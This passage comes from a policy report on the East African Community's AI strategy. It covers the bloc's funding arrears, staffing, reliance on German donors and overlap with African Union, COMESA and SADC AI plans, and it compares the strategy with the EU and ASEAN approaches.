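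Tanzania had paid its 2026/27 contribution in full by late August, but the new formula had not solved the problem of unpaid contributions. In early October, the speakers of the EAC's parliaments agreed to press their governments and finance ministries to pay, according to The Citizen's *EAC speakers agree to engage governments on unpaid contributions*. *South Sudan's EAC debt could rise to 24 million dollars, lawmaker warns* (Atem, 2026) reports a warning from a member of the regional parliament that South Sudan's debt alone could reach about $24 million if it keeps missing its annual payments. That is about three years of contributions at the old equal rate.

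The arrears have already affected EAC work. A Tanzanian member of parliament said in August that members of the regional Assembly had reportedly gone six months without their allowances. In June, Africa Intelligence's *EAC financial crisis jeopardises major infrastructure projects* (2026) reported that several large projects had stopped or slowed because the EAC could not give them enough support. A shared computing centre would need the same kind of support, and its chips would lose value while the partners waited for payments.

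Money has also become a political problem. The post of Secretary General usually rotates among the members, but in April the heads of state passed over South Sudan because of its unpaid contributions and appointed Stephen Mbundi of Tanzania, Africa Confidential reported. In October, Africa Intelligence's *New wave of turmoil paralyses East African Community* (2026) described debt, tension between some of the most active members and concern over a planned overhaul of the regional Assembly. Ministers still met and approved several texts in the following weeks, so "paralyses" is too strong. But those approvals cost little, and the same governments may be less willing to agree on who should host and pay for expensive equipment.

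### Staff

In August 2026 the Council lifted a recruitment freeze across the EAC's organs and institutions. Ministers meeting in Mombasa approved phased hiring and told the Secretariat to advertise 69 priority posts without further delay, according to New Vision's *EAC ministers approve phased recruitment to strengthen community institutions* (2026). They also approved job descriptions and an electronic recruitment system.

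It is unclear how many of those posts are at EASTECO, or how many people it employs now. The editorial board of its science journal has reported a lack of staff. The journal received 265 manuscripts between June 2025 and February 2026, and the board found that authors waited too long for a first decision. It blamed the delays partly on the staff shortage, although slow reviewers also contributed.

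Lifting the freeze removes one obstacle to hiring, but the EAC will also need money for salaries. If members pay late again, it could recruit AI specialists in 2027 and lose them a year later. Departures would be particularly damaging at EASTECO, where one or two people may hold most of the knowledge of the strategy. Short contracts would also make it harder to attract engineers whom banks and technology companies want to hire.

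### Germany's money and the worry about dependence

GIZ's €5 million commitment to the Alliance is almost certainly more than twice EASTECO's proposed budget for 2026/27, though GIZ will presumably spend it over several years. Split equally among the Partner States, it would come to €625,000 each over the whole project. That can pay for training, meetings and small research projects, but very little shared computing. Germany also supports the EAC in other fields, including through a separate €5 million partnership on Ebola and other outbreaks that the EAC announced in June.

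Joachim Schmitt of BMZ argued in August that no country could close East Africa's gap in AI alone. A more general argument for donor support is that each government has a reason to wait for another to pay, because all eight member states can benefit when one pays to develop a common course or collect Kiswahili recordings. Germany can cover the initial cost and make sure that the poorer states take part.

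Germany has also sped up the work. If the Alliance had waited for eight equal contributions, it might still not have opened its first call for universities. The European Union may provide more, since its representative in Kigali praised the Alliance and saw potential for a closer partnership.

The EAC's Legislative Assembly is more worried about relying on donors. They would provide about 42% of the EAC's 2026/27 budget, but nearly 88% of the supplementary budget that the Assembly passed in June. The budget committee warned that such dependence went against the EAC's aim of self-reliance, and the Assembly urged the Council to reduce it. Based on the two percentages, the EAC seems to rely on donors especially heavily when it wants to do something new.

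Activities may stop when a project ends. IUCEA and GIZ followed dSkills@EA with the Alliance, but there is no public plan for what would follow the Alliance. Donors can also influence priorities without imposing them, because officials tend to propose work that a donor is likely to fund. The Alliance's emphasis on practical degrees and women's participation is useful, but a government that cared most about safety tests or better electricity might have spent the money differently.

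Dependence on donors is also awkward for a plan that aims at AI sovereignty. But refusing German money would most likely mean less training, which would not give East Africans more control. A sensible compromise would be for donors to pay one-time costs, such as designing a course or recording speech, while the Partner States take over permanent costs, such as EASTECO's AI staff and regular progress reports. The Council could set dates for the handover now, while German funding is still available.

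### How earlier plans fared

The 30 resolutions from the 2024 science conference are the closest precedent for the declaration. The examples of progress that ministers heard in Kigali, such as training and scholarships, were all activities that EASTECO and IUCEA could run with willing partners. None required a government to pass a law or pay for shared infrastructure.

EAC plans have often slipped, and the late space strategy and struggling industrialisation strategy are only two examples. In the 2013 protocol on monetary union, the Partner States planned a single currency by 2024, but they later moved the target to 2031. A single currency is much harder than an AI strategy, because governments must give up control of interest rates and accept limits on borrowing. Even so, the states did not keep to their original date although the protocol was binding and set out detailed steps.

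The university network shows that the EAC can also work quickly. Its organisers had one clear task, a deadline for bids, an institution in charge and outside support. The EAC could fairly easily set a deadline and name an institution to take charge for each of the strategy's other projects.

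## How does the strategy fit with other African plans for AI?

The EAC strategy is one of several overlapping AI plans in Africa. All eight Partner States belong to the African Union, which adopted a continental AI strategy in 2024. Six also belong to the Common Market for Eastern and Southern Africa (COMESA), a trade bloc of 21 countries that is preparing its own AI strategy. The plans have broadly similar aims, and none is binding law. Conflicts are more likely later, if the blocs turn these aims into detailed rules for companies that trade across their borders.

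### The African Union's strategy

The African Union's Executive Council, made up of ministers, adopted the *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024) in Accra, Ghana, in July 2024. The continental strategy's five aims are to use AI for development, build skills and infrastructure, limit risks, attract investment and increase co-operation. Its priority sectors, like those in the EAC draft, include farming, health and education. Some similarity was likely, because Daniel Murenzi of the EAC contributed to the continental text, as did officials from COMESA and the Southern African Development Community (SADC).

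The continental strategy is much more specific about harms than the EAC's Kigali declaration. It covers disinformation, deepfakes, illegal surveillance and autonomous weapons. The African Union also recommends that states keep public registers of the AI systems in use, listing who may be affected, any incidents and how to complain. These registers would help East Africans who have a right to challenge automated decisions but don't know when software has made one.

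National governments have the "ultimate and critical responsibility" for carrying out the continental strategy, mainly through their own AI strategies. Regional blocs have a supporting role. The African Union wants them to help governments find gaps in existing laws, encourage investment, train their own staff and take part in regional forums. The African Union does not explicitly ask each bloc for an AI strategy, and the continental strategy's chapters on governance and implementation do not settle which bloc should lead when a country belongs to several.

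The African Union recommends a "regional" ethics board to review proposals for large new AI systems, but "regional" can mean one part of Africa or the whole continent. It is therefore unclear whether the EAC should set up such a board or rely on a continental one.

The African Union's AI strategy runs from 2025 to 2030. The Union set aside 2025 and 2026 for preparation, including national strategies, fundraising, an advisory board and centres of excellence. It plans a review in 2027 and intends to start the main projects in 2028. The EAC's strategy runs to 2031, so EASTECO could still adjust it after the 2027 review.

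#### Progress by late 2026

By April 2025 the African Union was describing a five-year implementation plan through which it supported member states, according to Future Media News (2025). The African Union (2026) later signed an agreement with Google on AI, cloud infrastructure and other digital work. The agreement is in tension with the Union's own strategy, under which AI development should depend mainly on investment by African governments and companies. The EAC has a similar problem because it relies on German money.

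The OECD's *AI governance in Africa* lists 17 of the African Union's 55 members as having adopted a national AI strategy by April 2026. The African Union counted six in July 2024, but the real increase is smaller than these figures suggest, because the OECD's list includes documents from Ghana and Tunisia that are older than the continental strategy and that the African Union did not count. Kenya and Rwanda are the only Partner States among the 17.

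There is less evidence of progress on the continental institutions. In May 2026, OECD.AI's summary of the plan, *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, still described the African Union's AI readiness index as planned, so EASTECO cannot yet count on a continental index to measure progress in the eight Partner States. The existence of the advisory board and the ethics board has not been confirmed.

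UNESCO had used its AI readiness assessment in six of the eight states by March 2026, according to allAfrica's *Regional Collaboration Critical for Africa's AI Future*. EASTECO could take some of its missing baseline figures from those assessments where governments agree to share the details.

### The Africa Declaration and the Africa AI Council

The Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence is easy to confuse with the EAC's declaration because ministers and officials signed it almost exactly a year earlier, also in Kigali. Its aims are to make African economies more competitive, make Africa a leader in ethical AI, and encourage responsible design and use. The signatories also committed to shared computing infrastructure, an "Africa-first" approach to markets and a $60 billion Africa AI Fund, according to the Centre for International Law in Singapore (CIL, 2025).

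Sixty billion dollars is nearly a fifth of the EAC's combined GDP. The amount pledged so far, if any, is unconfirmed. The EAC's planned AI fund could end up asking the same donors and investors for money.

AI Expo Africa's *Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists 52 states and the African Union as signatories. Tanzania and DR Congo, which together have roughly half of the EAC's people, are not on the list. IT-Online reports 49 states, so one of the counts may be wrong or out of date. A missing signature does not show that a government opposed the text, and both countries belong to the African Union, which is also listed.

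The declaration also proposed an Africa AI Council. The idea came from Smart Africa, an alliance of about 40 African countries and other partners, according to Brookings' *Building regional capacity for AI safety and security in Africa*. Smart Africa's board, which Rwanda's president Paul Kagame chairs, formally established the Council in November 2025, according to allAfrica's *The Smart Africa's Board Unveils the inaugural Africa AI Council* (2025). Participants at the EAC's Digital Leaders Forum worried about duplicating an African Union AI Council. They probably meant this one, although it belongs to Smart Africa.

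The Africa AI Council first met in person in early 2026 (Wolfenden, 2026, *Smart Africa Highlights Key Outcomes from Africa AI Council’s First In-Person Meeting*). Rwanda's ICT minister, Paula Ingabire, is a member, which gives the EAC an informal link to the Council. The eight independent members include executives from Google, Microsoft and Orange (The Herald, *Smart Africa’s board unveils inaugural AI council*). These companies know the technology well, but they have a commercial interest in the Council's advice to governments.

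Brookings recommends that the Council set up a temporary working group on AI safety and security and a permanent task force. The task force could test advanced general-purpose models, which the EAC would struggle to do alone. The Council's stated purpose is strategic co-operation, so governments would probably be free to ignore its advice.

### COMESA's planned AI frameworks

COMESA's work could affect companies more directly, because harmonising trade rules is one of its main activities. On 29 June 2026 it opened a four-day workshop in Nairobi with Kenya's government and the World Bank, according to its *Kenya Hosts Stakeholder Consultative Engagement on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Participants were to spend two days on AI and two on digital inclusion, which covers access for groups such as rural communities, refugees and people with disabilities.

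In July, Whitehead (2026) reported in *COMESA Launches National AI Strategy Consultations Across 21 Member States* that COMESA planned to consult all 21 members, starting with Kenya and Zambia. Ngotho (2026), in *Comesa seeks harmonised AI policies*, described the consultations as a way to gain the benefits of new technologies without creating new forms of inequality. COMESA also held a workshop in Kigali, according to ITWeb Africa's *COMESA maps regional AI strategy*, and opened another in Malawi in August.

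COMESA announced in Malawi that the results are supposed to include a regional AI strategy, an action plan, model policies and regulatory frameworks. A model policy is a text that governments can copy and adapt. It would save time for Burundi or Somalia, though both might receive a second model from the EAC. There is no report that COMESA has adopted any of these documents. Waitathu's *Comesa member States moot harmonised AI framework* also described the frameworks as still under development.

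The World Bank supports the consultations through its Inclusive Digitalisation in Eastern and Southern Africa (IDEA) programme. The programme is worth $2.5 billion over eight years and aims to bring internet access to 180 million people, allAfrica reported. Most of the money is for wider digital work, but the first phase includes a $10 million grant for COMESA. The grant is nearly four times EASTECO's proposed budget for 2026/27, though COMESA will presumably spend it over several years and on more than AI.

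DR Congo may have a particular reason to focus on COMESA. The first phase of IDEA, which is paying for internet connections, supports Angola, DR Congo and Malawi with $780 million from the World Bank and $100 million from France's development agency. The EAC's AI network, by contrast, launched without a lead university in DR Congo. Congolese officials who have time for only one programme's meetings might reasonably choose IDEA.

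### SADC and the overlapping memberships

SADC, a bloc of 16 southern African countries that includes Tanzania and DR Congo, has also begun developing an AI strategy and regulatory framework, according to Daily News' *Sadc develops regional AI strategy* (2026). In its own account of a ministers' meeting in Zimbabwe that June, SADC (2026) mentioned responsible adoption of AI but no AI strategy, so the work is probably at an early stage.

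A separate SADC model law on AI could be more useful to lawmakers. Delegates at a regional symposium urged SADC's Parliamentary Forum to finish the draft, according to ZBC News' *SADC PF Symposium urges region to embrace AI with responsible regulation*. Tanzania's parliament could base a Bill on the model law but would not have to.

| Partner State | COMESA member | SADC member | On AI Expo Africa's list of Africa Declaration signatories |
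|---|---|---|---|
| Burundi | Yes | No | Yes |
| DR Congo | Yes | Yes | No |
| Kenya | Yes | No | Yes |
| Rwanda | Yes | No | Yes |
| Somalia | Yes | No | Yes |
| South Sudan | No | No | Yes |
| Tanzania | No | Yes | No |
| Uganda | Yes | No | Yes |

DR Congo is in the most complicated position because it belongs to the EAC, COMESA and SADC, as well as the Central African bloc, which is preparing its own data rules. South Sudan belongs to neither COMESA nor SADC, so it will probably depend more on the EAC for model laws and advice.

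The same few officials often have to deal with several of these plans. Malawi's ICT minister, Shadric Namalomba, attended the SADC ministers' meeting in Zimbabwe, where AI was on the agenda, according to ITWeb Africa's *Southern Africa advances AI governance*. In August he was patron of COMESA's AI consultation in Malawi. A minister involved with both blocs could encourage them to use the same wording, but could also spend a lot of time approving similar documents.

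### What the overlap means for Kenya

Kenya has a national AI strategy and a draft policy, and it belongs to the EAC, COMESA and the African Union. It has also asked COMESA for a common framework, according to Eastleigh Voice's *Kenya pushes for common AI rules across COMESA*. Such a framework would make it easier for Kenyan software firms to sell abroad.

Kenya should have little trouble reconciling the general aims of these plans. The continental strategy and the Kigali declaration both favour risk-based regulation, shared computing, local data, better skills and support for African companies, and Kenya's own strategy has similar priorities. A Kenyan project to collect speech in local languages could count towards all three. The harder decisions will concern details that COMESA has not yet written and the EAC has not published.

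#### An invented example: software for scoring farmers

Suppose a Nairobi company sells software that helps lenders in Kenya, Uganda, Tanzania and Zambia decide which farmers should get loans. Suppose also that the EAC and COMESA both adopt binding rules. The EAC classes this use as high-risk and requires each system to be tested on local farmers before a lender can use it, while COMESA requires only registration.

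| Customer's country | EAC test | COMESA registration |
|---|---|---|
| Kenya | Required | Required |
| Uganda | Required | Required |
| Tanzania | Required | Not required |
| Zambia | Not required | Required |

The company can obey both sets of rules, but it has to pay to comply with each, and a small firm might stay out of Zambia as a result. The blocs could avoid most of this problem by accepting each other's paperwork. For example, COMESA could accept the EAC's test as proof of safety for its register.

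Contradictory rules would be worse. If the EAC required lenders to keep applicants' records for five years so that auditors could check for bias, and COMESA required lenders to delete the same records after two, a lender in Kampala could not obey both. The blocs are more likely to create such a conflict by accident than on purpose, because different experts may write each bloc's rules.

#### Procurement, data and funding

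The Kigali declaration leaves unclear what counts as "local" AI, and the other plans add to the uncertainty. If a Kenyan ministry wants a system for advising farmers, a Zambian firm is foreign under an East African preference, part of the home market in COMESA, and African under the Africa Declaration's "Africa-first" approach.

Data rules could become the most serious problem. The EAC has a draft framework for moving data across borders, and the African Union wants a regional instrument covering data transfers for AI. If COMESA adds its own conditions, Kenyan companies might have to meet three standards as well as Kenyan law. The EAC framework is the furthest along of the three, so the other two organizations could save time by building on it.

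The blocs may also compete for money and equipment. The African Union plans a fund for responsible AI, and the EAC and the Africa Declaration propose funds of their own. According to IT-Online, African ministers meeting in Cape Town endorsed a continent-wide push for shared AI infrastructure. One well-funded computing centre in East Africa could serve several of these plans, and would probably serve them better than three underfunded centres.

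#### Choosing the right forum

Having more than one plan is useful because the regional blocs suit different tasks. The OECD suggests that governments could set conditions for access to their markets when companies develop and run AI systems abroad. Kenya would have more bargaining power if it did this with COMESA than with the EAC, because COMESA includes Egypt and Ethiopia, so a foreign AI company would find it harder to withdraw from its market. The EAC is better suited to common degrees and Kiswahili tests, because its members already share institutions for higher education and language.

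The OECD also advises governments to appoint a focal point for regional AI work. In Kenya this might be an official who reads every draft from the EAC, COMESA and the African Union and objects when the definitions differ. The official could start now, while a definition can still be changed with an email, because COMESA is still gathering comments and Kenya has already taken part in its first consultation. Once ministers have approved two different texts, changing a definition could take years.

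### Which of these texts would bind Kenya?

Neither the AI strategies nor the two declarations would bind Kenya on their own. A bloc could change that by passing stronger rules, such as an EAC Act.

COMESA's Council of Ministers can also make regulations that bind member states. It approved new competition and consumer protection regulations in December 2025, and COMESA launched them in Zambia in February 2026 (Businge, 2026, *COMESA launches 2025 Competition and Consumer Protection Regulations*).

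These regulations cover digital platforms, including some uses of personal data across services, according to The Independent's *COMESA tightens competition rules on cross-border deals, digital platforms*. COMESA's first binding rules for a company with an AI product may therefore come from competition law, before it finishes its AI strategy. The EAC has its own competition authority, so companies in Kenya already deal with two regional competition regulators.

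If an EAC Act and a COMESA regulation on AI contradicted each other, no simple rule would determine which one applied. Article 130 of the EAC Treaty requires Partner States to honour their commitments to other international organisations, so Kenya could not use its EAC membership as an excuse to ignore COMESA. The governments would probably have to negotiate an exception or amend one of the texts. Tanzania and South Sudan would avoid this problem because they are not in COMESA.

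### The European and South-East Asian approaches

The European Union's AI Act is binding law in all 27 member countries. Companies that use AI in banned ways risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small firms. The bans took effect in February 2025 and the duties for developers of general-purpose models in August 2025. Most duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, some until December 2027 and others until August 2028.

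The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) took a much lighter approach. In 2024 it published a voluntary guide for organisations that develop or use AI, with principles such as fairness, transparency and human oversight. For example, the guide helps a company decide how closely a person should supervise a system, based on how likely and how serious any harm would be.

The EAC strategy is much closer in legal force to ASEAN's guide than to the EU's Act. But the guide and the Act mainly concern how organisations should build and use AI, while the EAC strategy is mostly about what governments should fund, teach and share. It most resembles the African Union's strategy in that respect.

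The EAC could still move towards the European model because, unlike ASEAN, it has a parliament that can pass regional laws. But the EU has far more money and staff, and it still proposed a delay, partly because technical standards for companies were not ready. The EAC would need such standards too, and regulators who can check whether a system meets them. A voluntary guide would be much quicker to produce, and EASTECO could revise it after seeing which parts hospitals, banks and software firms use.
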